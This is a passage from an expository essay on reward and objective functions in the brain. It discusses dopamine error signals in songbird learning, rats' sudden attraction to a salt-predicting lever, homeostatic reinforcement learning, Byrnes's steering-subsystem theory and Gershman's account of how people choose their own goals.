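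### A different algorithm or no objective?

ANCCR replaces prediction with a search for causes, but its central update still minimizes an objective function. The model keeps an estimate, M, of how strongly a cue precedes rewards. At each reward, M changes by α(E − M), where E is the cue's memory trace at that moment. Like the Rescorla-Wagner rule, this is gradient descent on half a squared error, here ½(E − M)². An animal that learned this way would still be reducing an error, but the error would concern what came before the reward. Jeong and colleagues say that their framework is compatible with prediction errors in general.

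Over the range that Burke and colleagues studied, mice learned about the same amount from an hour of training whether it contained six widely spaced rewards or a hundred closely spaced ones. This effect of the interval between rewards challenges the usual learning rule, along with the assumption from machine learning that each example contributes a step and more examples mean more learning. It gives no reason to doubt that the mice were learning to predict sugar.

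Action prediction errors also challenge the broader idea that reward is the only objective dopamine serves. A signal that reinforces whatever an animal usually does serves a different objective, predicting the animal's actions, which may or may not bring more reward. This fits better with the proposal by Marblestone and colleagues that brains use several cost functions than with the claim that reward is enough.

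The learning-rate accounts most weaken the evidence that brains contain a physical error signal. If dopamine only sets how fast an animal learns, the signal that determines which way synapses change is still missing, and the best-supported candidate for an objective in the brain is actually a control on the learning rule. An objective might still exist, but researchers would have to look for it elsewhere. The blocking experiment and the distributional recordings make it unlikely that all dopamine cells only set the learning rate, but this remains possible for dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, where the new results are concentrated.

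## How songbirds learn without an outside reward

In most of the dopamine experiments so far, researchers supplied the reward, usually a drink. A young male zebra finch learns to sing by copying the song of an adult male, normally his father, and gets no food or other outside reward for a good attempt. If prediction errors drive this learning, the bird's own brain has to produce the reward.

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Neural mechanism of dopamine modulating singing related behavior in songbirds*, divide song learning into two phases. In the sensory phase, the young bird listens to his tutor and forms a memory of the song, called the template. In the sensorimotor phase, he sings, listens to himself and adjusts until his song becomes stable. Juveniles need to hear themselves to learn, according to the Simons Foundation's *How Practice Makes Perfect* (2017). They do not seem to need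 an audience. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2021), in *Intrinsic motivation for singing in songbirds is enhanced by temporary singing suppression*, note that zebra finches sing many renditions with no apparent listener.

The songbird brain has a network devoted to singing. A region called HVC sets the timing of the song and drives the pathway to the vocal muscles. A second pathway from HVC runs through Area X, part of the basal ganglia, the group of deep brain structures that includes the striatum. Area X is essential for learning to sing and receives dense connections from dopamine cells in the VTA, a region of the midbrain.

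### Dopamine and wrong notes

Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues (2016), in *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds*, compare the bird's problem with practising the piano, where an A-sharp is right or wrong only at a particular point in the piece. To test whether dopamine cells register such errors, they made it sound to adult finches as if they had sung a wrong note. A computer recognised one chosen syllable as the bird sang it and, on 44% of renditions on average, played a 50-millisecond snippet of sound over it. The snippet was no louder than normal song, and for ten of the 26 birds it came from another of the bird's own syllables.

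Of 125 cells recorded in the VTA, 17 responded to the errors. Their firing fell by an average of 75% shortly after a distorted syllable. When the computer did not distort the syllable, their firing rose by an average of 77% just after the distortion would have come. The researchers confirmed that 14 of the 125 cells projected to Area X, and 13 of those 14 were among the 17 that responded to errors.

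The rise is the more informative result, because an undistorted syllable is only the bird's ordinary song. A rise makes sense if the bird had come to expect worse. If a clean syllable scores 1 and a distorted one 0, distorting half the renditions makes the expected score 0.5, so a clean syllable gives an error of +0.5. Distorting only a fifth makes the expected score 0.8 and the error +0.2. Gadagkar and colleagues tested this in ten birds, distorting one syllable about half the time and another about a fifth of the time. Clean renditions raised firing by 67% for the first syllable and 22% for the second. The same arithmetic predicts a deeper drop when a rarely distorted syllable goes wrong (−0.8 against −0.5), but the drops were similar, at 63% and 59%. Gadagkar and colleagues point out that mammalian dopamine cells also scale only weakly with negative errors, so the mismatch doesn't show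 that song errors are signalled differently from food errors. The evidence for a graded error therefore comes from the rises in firing.

To test whether the cells were responding to the snippet because the birds disliked its sound, the researchers played recordings of clean and distorted song to the same birds while they were silent. The cells responded no differently to the two recordings. The distortion changed their response only when it seemed to come from the bird itself.

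But these adults had already mastered their song, so their usual performance nearly matched the template. The cells might have been responding to how each syllable differed from the bird's usual performance, not from the template. Studying young birds can separate the two possibilities, because their song is still changing. If the usual performance were the standard, any departure from it should lower dopamine, even one that brought the song closer to the template.

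### Following young birds for weeks

Jonathan Kasdin, Alison Duffy and colleagues, including Gadagkar, tested this in *Natural behavior is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, published in *Nature* in March 2025. Columbia's Zuckerman Institute describes the work in *Songbirds Highlight Dopamine's Role in Learning*. The team recorded six young finches for 40 days and measured dopamine in Area X with a fluorescent sensor. They used an AI system to help identify thousands of syllables a day and scored each rendition by how close it came to the bird's eventual adult version. Dopamine rose after renditions closer to the adult version and fell after those further from it, which habit cannot explain.

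The Simons Foundation's *Singing Finches Tell Us How Dopamine Levels Guide Adolescent Learning* (2025) also reports that the song later shifted towards the renditions that had come with more dopamine, and that the dopamine signal depended on a whole run of past attempts, not only the latest one. A reward prediction error also depends on a run of past attempts. With a learning rate of 0.1, for instance, the latest attempt contributes a tenth of the new expectation and earlier attempts contribute the rest.

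Kasdin and colleagues compared each rendition with the song the bird ended up singing, not directly with the tutor's song. If dopamine strengthened whatever it happened to follow, with no template involved, the same correlation would appear, because the adult song would consist of the renditions that dopamine had followed. This is unlikely, since birds end up sounding like their fathers, but the correlation alone is better evidence that dopamine shapes the song than that the tutor's song determines the dopamine signal.

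Qi, Schreiner and colleagues (2025) reached much the same conclusion in *Dual neuromodulatory dynamics underlie birdsong learning*, which *Nature* published on the same day. They conclude that dopamine in the basal ganglia encodes the quality of performance during self-directed learning. The *Author Correction* to the Columbia paper, issued by February 2026, explains that converting the audio files had cut off the loudest parts of the signal in 15.9% of the audio data. The team reran every analysis on the original recordings and says the conclusions stand. The *Author Correction* to the paper by Qi and colleagues concerns two panels of one figure, in which some syllable durations and amplitudes had been matched with the wrong dopamine trace.

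All of this evidence is correlational, and the causal tests come from other work. Zhong and colleagues cite an experiment in which depleting dopamine in Area X during the learning period left young zebra finches poor at imitating their tutor. That experiment concerns real song learning, but depleting dopamine also removes anything else it does in Area X. In adults, researchers have used light to excite or inhibit the dopamine axons in Area X when a bird sang certain versions of a syllable, and the pitch of later renditions shifted. This method controls dopamine from moment to moment, but the experiments only made small changes to a song the bird had already learned.

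### How a stored song could produce an error signal

Dopamine cells need to receive the result of a comparison, and one likely source is a high-level auditory area called AIV. *A role for descending auditory cortical projections in songbird vocal learning* reports that cells near AIV that project to the dopamine midbrain responded quickly to disrupted feedback while the bird was singing. In another experiment, stimulating the axons from AIV to the VTA whenever an adult bird sang a syllable at a certain pitch taught it to avoid that pitch. More activity on this route therefore works as a penalty. Nobody knows how the activity comes to reflect the tutor's song.

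Gong, Duarte and colleagues (2025) propose in *Correctness is its own reward*, a preprint from Duke University, that the same circuit memorises the song and detects errors in it. In their model, the circuit receives one input that carries sound and another from HVC, where different cells fire at different moments of the song and so act as a clock. While the young bird listens to his tutor, the circuit learns to cancel the sound expected at each moment.

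Suppose a syllable of the tutor's song excites a cell in the bird's brain with a strength of 5. As the bird hears the song repeatedly, inhibition timed to that syllable grows until it also reaches 5, and the cell falls silent. When the bird later practices the syllable, its own version may excite the cell with a strength of 8. The inhibition still subtracts 5, and the remaining 3 signals an error. If the bird's version excited the cell too weakly, the cell would stay silent despite the error, so the circuit needs many cells that respond to different sounds to register every kind of mistake.

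Gong and colleagues built four versions of the circuit that differed in their wiring and in which connections learned. They compared these with images of activity in an auditory area of adult finches, taken while noise covered half the renditions of a syllable and again after the birds had been deafened. All four versions reproduced the response to noise, in which a small set of cells became more active, but only two reproduced the larger response after deafening. One of these two stores the song in the connections from HVC, and it failed when the researchers made those connections as sparse as anatomists have found them to be. In the other, Hebbian plasticity strengthens the connections between excitatory cells and neighbouring inhibitory cells that are active together, so familiar activity comes to suppress itself. Anatomical evidence thus helped the researchers choose between learning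 rules, which they could not have done from the bird's behaviour alone.

The simulated circuit also learned in two stages. First, its responses to mismatches grew stronger, though it still responded least to sound close to silence. Then it came to respond least to the tutor's song. If the model is right, recordings made during tutoring should show sensitivity to errors before they show an accurate target, and the relevant synaptic changes should occur between excitatory cells and local inhibitory cells.

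To find out whether such a signal could teach singing, Gong and colleagues connected the circuit to a simple reinforcement learner. Leaving out a scaling constant, its rules for each syllable are

δ = −E − V

μ ← μ + αδ(a − μ)

V ← V + αδ

Here E is the average activity of the error cells, so −E is the reward. V is the reward expected for that syllable, μ is the bird's average version of it, and a is the latest attempt, which varies at random around μ. The first rule is a simple form of the TD error. Suppose the tutor's version has a value of 10, the bird's average is 6, and E is the distance from the target, so V is −4. With a learning rate of 0.1, an attempt at 7 gives E = 3 and δ = +1, and the average moves to 6.1. An attempt at 5 gives E = 5 and δ = −1. Since a − μ is also −1, the product is positive, so the average again moves to 6.1. The bird learns as much from bad attempts as from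 good ones, and it never computes a gradient through its vocal organ. This update rule has the same form as the one developers use to train a chatbot on scored answers.

The simulated learner matched the tutor's syllables within 2,500 attempts. Its task was easier than a finch's, though, because it mixed ready-made fragments of sound instead of controlling muscles. The supporting evidence is also limited because the imaging data came from adults, while the theory concerns what happens in a juvenile before he can sing. The model shows that local plasticity could be enough to build an internal reward, but it is still not known whether finches build theirs this way.

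### Dopamine also affects how birds sing

Saravanan, Hoffmann and colleagues (2019), in *Dopamine Depletion Affects Vocal Acoustics and Disrupts Sensorimotor Adaptation in Songbirds*, created errors in a more natural way than covering a syllable with a burst of sound. They fitted adult Bengalese finches, a related species, with tiny headphones that played each bird's own song back to it almost instantly, one semitone (about 6% in frequency) too high or too low. For 14 days they tracked whether the birds changed their pitch to compensate. Six birds had intact brains, and in eight others a toxin had destroyed dopamine axons in Area X.

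The birds with damaged axons were severely impaired at compensating, which supports the idea that dopamine carries the error. But lesioned birds also sang lower and lower over the following days, whether the researchers shifted the pitch they heard up, down or not at all. If the researchers had only shifted the pitch up, they could have mistaken this drift for learning, because a bird that hears itself too high should sing lower. Saravanan and colleagues conclude that dopamine helps produce song as well as process errors.

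Depletion could also impair learning in a third way. Zhong and colleagues report that it makes a male's solitary song less variable. In the model's rule for μ, learning depends on the difference between an attempt and the average, so a bird whose song varies less learns less, even with a perfect error signal. This makes depletion experiments hard to interpret, which is a good reason to give more weight to the experiments with brief pulses of light.

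A female's presence also changes the dopamine signal. When a male sings to a female, dopamine in Area X rises and his song becomes less variable. Blocking one type of dopamine receptor there makes his courtship song as variable as his solitary song. *Dopamine modulation of learning and memory in the prefrontal cortex* mentions recordings in which social context strongly affected dopamine cells, which the original researchers interpreted as a response to the female's "approval". If they are right, courtship provides an outside reward that solitary practice lacks. An experimenter who measured dopamine without knowing whether a female was present could easily mistake her effect for an evaluation of the song.

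The most surprising complication comes from a July 2026 preprint by Xiao and Roberts, *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong*. A finch repeats its syllables in a fixed sequence, the motif, which lasts about a second. In adults, dopamine in Area X peaked as each motif began, before there was much singing to evaluate. Xiao and Roberts also reanalysed the data of Qi and colleagues, covering 7,029 motifs from five juveniles aged 63 to 91 days. Over those weeks, the dopamine peak moved from near the end of the motif towards the start. This resembles the shift from juice to cue in TD learning, with a completed motif in place of the juice. Jeong and colleagues had looked for this kind of gradual backward movement in mice and failed to find it. The resemblance is imperfect, because the most consistent change across birds was that the late response weakened, not that the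 early one strengthened. Xiao and Roberts do not claim that the birds run the standard algorithm.

They also blocked the signal in 17 adults by inhibiting dopamine axons in Area X for 100 milliseconds per target, at a fixed point in each bird's song, over an average of nine days. The song deteriorated significantly in seven of the ten birds whose inhibition fell near the start or end of the motif, but in only one of the seven whose inhibition fell in the middle. That difference is only just significant (p = 0.036, one-sided), and would not have been with one fewer affected bird among the ten. The damage was often worst after the inhibition had stopped, and four birds gradually dropped syllables, some of them losing nearly everything they had learned as juveniles. They still sang as often as before.

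Exciting or inhibiting dopamine release within the motif shifts pitch in opposite directions, and the song recovers once the manipulation stops. At the motif's boundaries, stimulation had no detectable effect in five birds, but inhibition did lasting harm. An error signal for individual syllables does not predict this result. Xiao and Roberts suggest that a finished song needs continuing dopamine at its start to stay intact. Inhibition might instead act as a false error signal that teaches the bird that starting the motif is a mistake. That would fit the extra introductory notes the affected birds began to sing, but not the fact that the damage kept growing after the light was turned off.

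### Where the template comes from

Young songbirds may need no outside reward to practise, but other birds seem to influence what they practise. *Fluorescent Biosensors for Neurotransmission and Neuromodulation* describes an experiment where a live tutor's song triggered dopamine release in the HVC of young finches, but a recording of the same tutor did not. When the researchers artificially activated this dopamine input during playback, the young birds copied the recording. Zhong and colleagues also report that blocking dopamine in HVC during tutoring prevented imitation. In *Song preferences predict the quality of vocal learning in zebra finches*, Rodríguez-Saltos, Bhise and colleagues (2023) let juveniles press keys to hear either their father or a familiar neighbour. On average, the juveniles preferred their father's song early in learning, and the strength of such preferences predicted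 how well they learned. So dopamine probably acts in HVC when a young bird stores a song to copy, and later in Area X when he tries to sing it.

This resembles Marblestone and colleagues' example of the duckling that imprints on its parent. The finch's objective comes from its tutor rather than its genes, since a different tutor would have given it a different one. But a general-purpose learner could not have acquired it from the same sounds. The bird needs a circuit that treats one song among the noises of the nest as a target, times the comparison to its own singing, and sends the result to the cells that control its voice.

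The innate part also limits what the template can contain. In *Mind the gap*, Araki, Bandi and Yazaki-Sugiyama (2016) had Bengalese finches raise young zebra finches. The young birds learned their foster parents' syllables but sang them with the silent gaps of zebra finch song instead of their foster parents' rhythm.

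## Salt appetite and the question of where rewards come from

A thirsty mouse learns which odour predicts water, and a young finch learns to match a song he has memorised. In both cases the learning rule needs a reward, and Daw's question of how the brain sets its value is still open. Salt is useful for studying this question because the same taste can be disgusting or delicious depending on how much sodium the body already has.

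### A cue that rats had learned to avoid

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) trained 12 rats with three metal levers. Whenever the first lever came out of the wall, a tube delivered salt water about three times as concentrated as seawater straight into the rat's mouth. The second lever predicted sugar water, and the third predicted nothing. The rats soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever, but they turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

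After at least 50 pairings of the lever with salt, the researchers injected the rats with a diuretic and a hormone that together imitate a severe lack of sodium, a state the rats had never experienced. The next day, the levers appeared without any liquid. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it came out and within a few seconds were sniffing, grasping and nibbling it, even though salt that strong had tasted disgusting every time they had tried it.

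The rats' behaviour towards the other two levers did not change, so the injections had not made levers attractive in general. The injections might have weakened every learned aversion, and a lever that predicted another unpleasant taste would have been a stricter control for this. But losing an aversion would not explain why the rats gnawed the salt lever.

Later that day, the researchers gave the rats the strong salt solution again. The rats showed facial reactions that indicate pleasure, such as sticking out the tongue, 40 times as often as on any earlier day. Five days later, after the rats had restored their sodium levels, the lever had lost much of its appeal, even though the solution had been pleasant the last time they tasted it.

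TD learning with stored values cannot produce the first approach. Suppose training has brought the lever's value to −1, the salt is now worth +1, and the learning rate is 0.1. The value would need seven new pairings of lever and salt to rise above zero, but the rats changed their behaviour before any new pairing. Describing the situation as "lever, with low sodium" does not help either, because the learner has never been in that situation and has no stored value for it. The most similar situation it knows is one where the lever was bad.

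The rats must have remembered that the lever predicted a salty taste separately from how good or bad that taste had been. A brain with that memory can work out what the taste is worth to the body in its present state. An animal's reward therefore differs from the maze-solving network's reward, which had no further role once training ended, whereas changing the rats' sodium level changed their behaviour before they had learned anything new.

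### "Wanting" computed afresh

Robinson and Berridge explain the result with a theory that divides reward into parts. Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge (2009), in *Dissecting components of reward*, name three: "liking", the pleasure of a reward; "wanting", the pull that a reward or its cue exerts; and learning, which includes predicting one event from another. In the theory, wanting depends on what the animal has learned and on the state of its brain at that moment. If we leave out later events, the formula for the pull of a cue is

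wanting = r + log κ

where r is the value learned in the past and κ represents the current bodily state. In the state in which the animal was trained, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so a lever with r = −1 repels the rat. If κ rises to 7.4, its natural logarithm is 2, and the lever attracts the rat with a strength of +1.

The formula allows an instant reversal but leaves out how a lack of sodium sets κ. The factor also has to apply to salt alone, because the pull of the sugar lever didn't change. The rat still has to remember what the lever predicts to know that it concerns salt, and Robinson and Berridge accept this. They describe that memory as a model of the sensation, with no record of the salt ever having been good.

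A rat that could use such a model for any kind of planning should also start to perform actions that had earned it salt. Robinson and Berridge cite earlier experiments in which rats failed to do so until they had tasted salt while deprived of it. They suggest that their own result differed because their experiment included a distinctive cue that could itself become attractive. Other studies support this. According to *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, salt-deprived rats sought out and drank a sour or bitter liquid that they had previously tasted mixed with salt, though it now contained none and they had not yet tasted salt while deprived. So salt's new value changes some kinds of behaviour at once and others only after the rat has tasted salt while deprived, which counts against a single all-purpose planner.

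The role of dopamine is less clear. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, concluded that dopamine produces wanting, not pleasure or reward learning. The claim about learning is hard to maintain now that optical stimulation of dopamine cells has restored learning in rats in a blocking experiment, though dopamine could produce both wanting and learning. In separate rats, Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that builds up in recently active cells. Fos in the VTA was more than 450% above normal in salt-deprived rats that saw the lever. But *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens had no effect on salt appetite. That experiment tested the appetite for salt itself, so it does not show whether blocking the receptors would affect the pull of a cue.

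The salt experiment is also weak evidence that wanting and liking are separate, because both changed together. Over 80% of the rats made pleasure reactions to the lever alone, before any salt arrived. The better-known argument for separating them comes from addiction. Berridge and Robinson's *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction* attributes addiction to an excessive growth of wanting, which depends on different brain circuits from pleasure.

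### Reward as a return to balance

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive the value of a reward from the needs of the body. They treat the body's condition as a point in a space with one dimension for each thing the body regulates, such as temperature, glucose or water. One point in this space, the set point, is the ideal. The animal's drive, D, grows with its distance from the set point, and the reward of an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

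reward = D(before) − D(after)

If the drive is the squared distance from the set point, an animal three units short of water has a drive of 9. A drink of one unit lowers the drive to 4, so it is worth 9 − 4 = 5. For an animal already one unit over, the same drink raises the drive from 1 to 4 and is worth 1 − 4 = −3. Likewise, one unit of salt is worth −1 to a rat at its set point and 5 to a rat three units short.

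Keramati and Gutkin combine several needs so that a strong need reduces the value of satisfying another. One drive function that does this is the square root of the sum of the fourth powers of the distances, which equals the squared distance when there is only one need. Suppose an animal is three units short of both food and water. Its drive is √(81 + 81) = 12.7, and one unit of water lowers it to √(16 + 81) = 9.8. The drink is worth 2.9, compared with 5 for an animal that is equally thirsty but not hungry. Keramati and Gutkin cite findings consistent with this, such as that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour.

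The same curve makes the animal averse to risk. An animal three units short can have one unit for certain, worth 5, or take an even chance of two units or none. Two units are worth 9 − 1 = 8, so the gamble is worth 4 on average, and the animal should prefer the certain drink.

Keramati and Gutkin also prove that an animal that seeks as much of this reward as possible keeps its body as close to balance as possible, provided that it discounts later rewards. For any route that ends at the set point,

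total discounted reward = D(start) − (1 − γ) × total discounted drive

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose an animal starts two units short, with a drive of 4, and can drink one unit per step. If it drinks at once, its drive is 1 after the first step and 0 after the second. With γ = 0.9, its total reward is 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 3.9. If it waits one step before drinking, the total is 0.9 × 3 + 0.81 × 1 = 3.51. Without discounting, both routes earn exactly 4, and so would a route on which the animal nearly died of thirst before recovering. On this account, discounting, which TD models usually just assume, has a purpose.

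The definition also helps avoid circularity. Keramati and Gutkin point out that theories of learning explain behaviour by the pursuit of reward, while behaviourists define reward as whatever animals pursue. But a lack of water or sodium can be measured without watching what the animal does, so the theory makes predictions that could fail. For example, if an animal is two units short, a serving of five units overshoots by three and is worth 4 − 9 = −5, so the animal should avoid it. Models that multiply the size of a reward by the level of need predict instead that a larger serving is always better.

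The definition of reward alone does not explain the salt experiment. A simple learner that stores a value for each action in each bodily state would have to experience low sodium before it had any values for that state. Keramati and Gutkin describe a second version, in which the animal learns what outcome to expect and then calculates how much that outcome would reduce its current drive. This version can explain the rats' response to the salt lever, as long as the rat's brain treats a salty taste as a sign of sodium. The rats had never had a shortage that salt relieved, so this link is probably innate.

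Animals seem to judge a drink by its taste and feel before it has any effect on the body. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin simulated, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth but not one that delivered it directly to the stomach. The same total amount of water satisfied them whichever way it arrived. The reward is thus an estimate of the coming benefit, and it can be wrong, as with saccharin, which tastes like food but contains no calories.

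Some behaviour starts before there is any imbalance to correct. Rats that received alcohol after a particular cue each day at first became colder, but over eight days this drop disappeared. On the ninth day they got the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's model learns to do this too, since warming up early keeps the total deviation small. They argue that the wanting theory cannot explain it, because the animal's temperature is still normal when the cue appears, so no bodily need makes warming attractive.

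The brain has part of the wiring for such a system. Cells in the lateral hypothalamus, a region that monitors the body's condition, respond to hunger and excite dopamine cells in the VTA. Dopamine cells also have receptors for hormones that reflect hunger and stored energy. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that dopamine cells' response to salt depends on the animal's sodium balance. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies Keramati and Gutkin's theory to such responses.

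The theory is less convincing on overeating. To explain why animals eat rich food when they are full, Keramati and Gutkin add a constant, T, that is unrelated to need to the reward of such food. This makes the simulated animal overeat, but if theorists can add rewards unrelated to any need, the definition explains much less. Keramati and Gutkin also acknowledge that the theory covers only rewards linked to a regulatory system, and they leave social rewards and the appeal of novelty to future work.

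### A teacher inside the brain

Steve Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has proposed an account of the brain that covers those missing rewards. Adam Marblestone adopted it in a 2025 essay in the magazine Asterisk. The account divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem consists mainly of the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum. It starts with almost no useful information and builds a model of the world from experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly innate. It runs reflexes and sends the signals that train the learning subsystem.

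Survival and reproduction would be useless as training signals, because an animal can't learn from its own death. Marblestone therefore supposes that animals evolved many intermediate rewards, which differ between species. Food and warmth are obvious ones. Beavers may have a reward for picking up sticks, and human infants seem drawn to faces and voices. In 2016, Marblestone, Wayne and Kording proposed that brains use many cost functions. Marblestone's later account suggests where those functions are located and how they connect to what the animal has learned.

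The hardest part is explaining how a learned concept can set off an innate response. Marblestone's example is the shame of making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. Genes cannot specify a circuit that detects admired scientists, because that concept has to be learned, and the genome cannot determine in advance which cells in the cortex will represent it.

Byrnes answers that the brain learns to predict its own innate responses. Marblestone explained the idea to Patel using the example of a spider. An innate circuit makes a person flinch when something small and dark moves quickly towards them. Another group of cells, perhaps in the amygdala, receives input from the cortex and learns to predict the flinch a moment before it happens. If cortical cells for "spider" and "kitchen" are both active just before the person flinches, both become predictors at first. But the person spends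 many hours in the kitchen without flinching, so the connection from "kitchen" weakens and the one from "spider" survives. The cells for "spider" are also active when someone says the word, so telling the person that there is a spider on their back can set off the innate response, even though humans did not evolve a detector for that sentence.

Byrnes calls these predictors Thought Assessors and suggests there may be hundreds or thousands of them, each trained on a different signal from the steering subsystem. One predicts how good or bad a thought is overall, and others predict particular reactions, such as crying or goosebumps.

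One predictor on Marblestone's list predicts whether the animal is about to taste salt, which suggests how the theory would explain the behavior of Robinson and Berridge's rats. During training, this predictor learns to respond to the lever. When sodium falls, the hypothalamus assigns a positive value to the prediction of salt, and the lever becomes attractive without further learning. Critics of scalar reward saw the same advantage in keeping separate scores for food and water. Byrnes himself has found the details difficult. He marked his first attempt to explain the experiment, *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, as containing "lots of mistakes and confusions" and referred readers to a later essay, *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*.

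### The evidence for a steering subsystem

Marblestone cites a 2023 survey of cell types in the mouse brain by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found a disproportionate number of the distinct types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this if evolution had put much of its species-specific detail there and left the cortex to a more uniform learning procedure. But these regions also control breathing, temperature, hormones and sleep, which could require many cell types even if none of them helped train the cortex.

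Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and increase social contact when the mouse rejoins others. David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech found a different set of hypothalamic cells that combine the animal's drive with social contact to control mating. If mice have a set point for company, at least one social reward could fit Keramati and Gutkin's formula, with isolation in place of thirst. These circuits are good evidence that a social need can have a physical basis outside the cortex, but they do not show that the signals train predictors.

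A steering subsystem also needs information about the world that does not depend on what the cortex has learned. The superior colliculus, a visual area in the midbrain, could supply it. Marblestone describes it as mostly innate and quick to detect motion, faces and threats. Simple detectors can be enough to start more complex learning. In 2012 Ullman, Harari and Dorfman proposed a model in which an infant can innately detect when one object sets another in motion. The model uses this cue to label hands, and then uses hands, with an innate face detector, to learn where people are looking. It shows that such a sequence could work, but doesn't establish that infants follow it.

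In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes argues for the theory using the example of MuZero, a game-playing program. He points out that if its reward were always zero, it would act at random forever and would never start to fight for justice. He concludes that even our highest motives must come, directly or indirectly, from a reward function centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem. The example supports the claim that a learner of this kind needs some source of value, but it doesn't show where in the brain that source is. The evidence for its location has to come from the circuits found in rodents.

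### Objections to the division

Many researchers reject the idea that the cortex starts with nothing useful in it. Byrnes lists among them evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who think evolution equipped the mind with specialised modules. He also lists Joshua Tenenbaum and others who model thinking as inference with probabilistic programs. Another view is that the cortex is like a network that evolution has already trained, so experience only has to adjust it. Byrnes counts Randall O'Reilly and many other connectionists, who model the brain with neural networks, among those who accept that the cortex starts with nothing useful in it.

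A mixed answer would weaken the theory less than this dispute suggests, because a cortex with a good deal of innate structure could still learn from signals sent by the hypothalamus. But that innate structure would weaken the claim that those signals, together with experience, explain most of what the cortex comes to do. If the cortex had an innate concept of a face or a rival, there would be less need for a separate system to identify faces or rivals for it.

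The steering subsystem may be less fixed than the theory implies. *Salt Appetite Is Reduced by a Single Experience of Drinking Hypertonic Saline* (Greenwood, Greenwood and colleagues, 2014) found that 24 hours of drinking salt water reduced rats' later appetite for salt. Dehydration and salty food did not have this effect. So experience can alter even a basic innate drive, although we can't tell from the behaviour where in the brain the change occurred.

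Byrnes replies that plasticity is not the same as learning from scratch. Almost any program has numbers that change as it runs, such as a counter, and a hypothalamus could have adjustable settings without building a model of the world. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because its supporters could describe any change found in the hypothalamus as a change to a setting. Finding hypothalamic cells that respond to an arbitrary learned sight would not settle whether the hypothalamus learns from scratch, since according to the theory, learned predictors elsewhere send it such signals. Researchers would have to find out which synapses had changed.

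Few people have tested the central mechanism directly. Marblestone says that neither the biology nor the algorithms in Byrnes's hypotheses are fully worked out, and that testing them without a better map of the brain would be "something of a fishing expedition". He told Patel that the work was very speculative and that it was hard to name the exact next experiment. One possible experiment is to silence the cells that produce an innate reaction while an animal learns about a cue. If the theory is right, the animal should still learn what the cue looks like and what follows it, but it should not form a predictor of the reaction. After the cells are restored, the cue should not trigger the reaction until the animal has had new experience.

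### Goals that no bodily need fixes

People set themselves goals that bodily needs and social instincts do not explain, such as breaking a window-cleaning record. In *Subjective functions* (2025), Gershman argues that the ability to make new objective functions may be an important feature of human intelligence. He asks what principle people use to choose among possible goals, and calls such a principle a subjective function because it depends on the state of the person using it.

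Gershman's proposal has two levels. At the lower level, the person pursues a goal and gets a reward of 1 on reaching it and 0 otherwise. Ordinary TD learning estimates the value of each situation for reaching that goal. At the upper level, Gershman suggests, the person chooses the goal with the highest expected prediction error, which is the sum of the TD errors the person can expect on the way to it. Choosing the goal with the highest value would not work well, because the person would keep returning to whatever was easiest.

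Suppose that someone has two steps to go to the exit of a maze. They estimate the value of the start at 0.2 and of the halfway point at 0.5, and the exit is worth 1. Without discounting, the errors are 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. They add up to 0.8, which is the true value of 1 minus the first estimate of 0.2. The estimate for the halfway point cancels out. In general,

expected prediction error = V − V̂

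where V is the value that the person would actually achieve and V̂ is their present estimate of it. The formula assumes that the estimate stays fixed, or changes slowly, while the person works it out.

The formula gives higher scores to goals where people can do better than they expect. Tying a shoelace might have a true value and an estimate of 0.9, which gives a score of 0. Playing a concerto tomorrow without having learned the violin might have a true value and an estimate of 0.01, which also gives 0. Learning to juggle, with a true value of 0.6 and an estimate of 0.2, scores 0.4, so the person takes up juggling. As they improve, their estimate rises to 0.6, the score falls to 0 and they look for something else. Gershman also describes a mixture of this score and ordinary value, since people keep doing some things they have mastered.

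Under Gershman's rule, an agent that chooses its own rewards would gain nothing by deciding that everything is rewarding, because it would expect the rewards and no positive surprise would remain. It could keep its estimates low by learning slowly, but then it would achieve less.

Some of the evidence comes from children's play. Chu and Schulz attached pencils to a wall, some within easy reach and others so high that a child had to jump. Four- and five-year-olds mostly took an easy one when asked to fetch a pencil, but tended to jump when invited to play a game to get one. In a similar experiment, all the children walked straight to a box of stickers when told to fetch them, but most followed a spiral on the floor when told to play. Gershman infers that children who choose their own goals prefer those with less predictable and more informative results. The findings fit his formula, though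 they would also fit a simpler preference for novelty or movement.

Adults tend to choose tasks on which they are improving, and their reported happiness in a gambling experiment depended strongly on recent prediction errors. The theory can also explain why people sometimes avoid information and sometimes seek it. Those who overestimate their prospects should expect bad surprises and avoid information, while those who underestimate them should expect good surprises. But this explanation can account for either choice if the theorist decides afterwards whether the person was an optimist. To test it, researchers would have to measure the person's estimate first. Gershman says the framework is not yet a practical algorithm, and he leaves open whether it can quantitatively predict which goals people choose and whether dopamine has a causal role in those choices.

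### Can a self-made objective explain its maker?

Once people have chosen a goal, they usually pursue it efficiently, however odd it is. Gershman mentions Bruce Masters, who held the record for the most pubs visited, at 46,495. His goal explains why he went into the next pub, and probably why he planned his route as he did, but not why he chose to visit pubs rather than castles.

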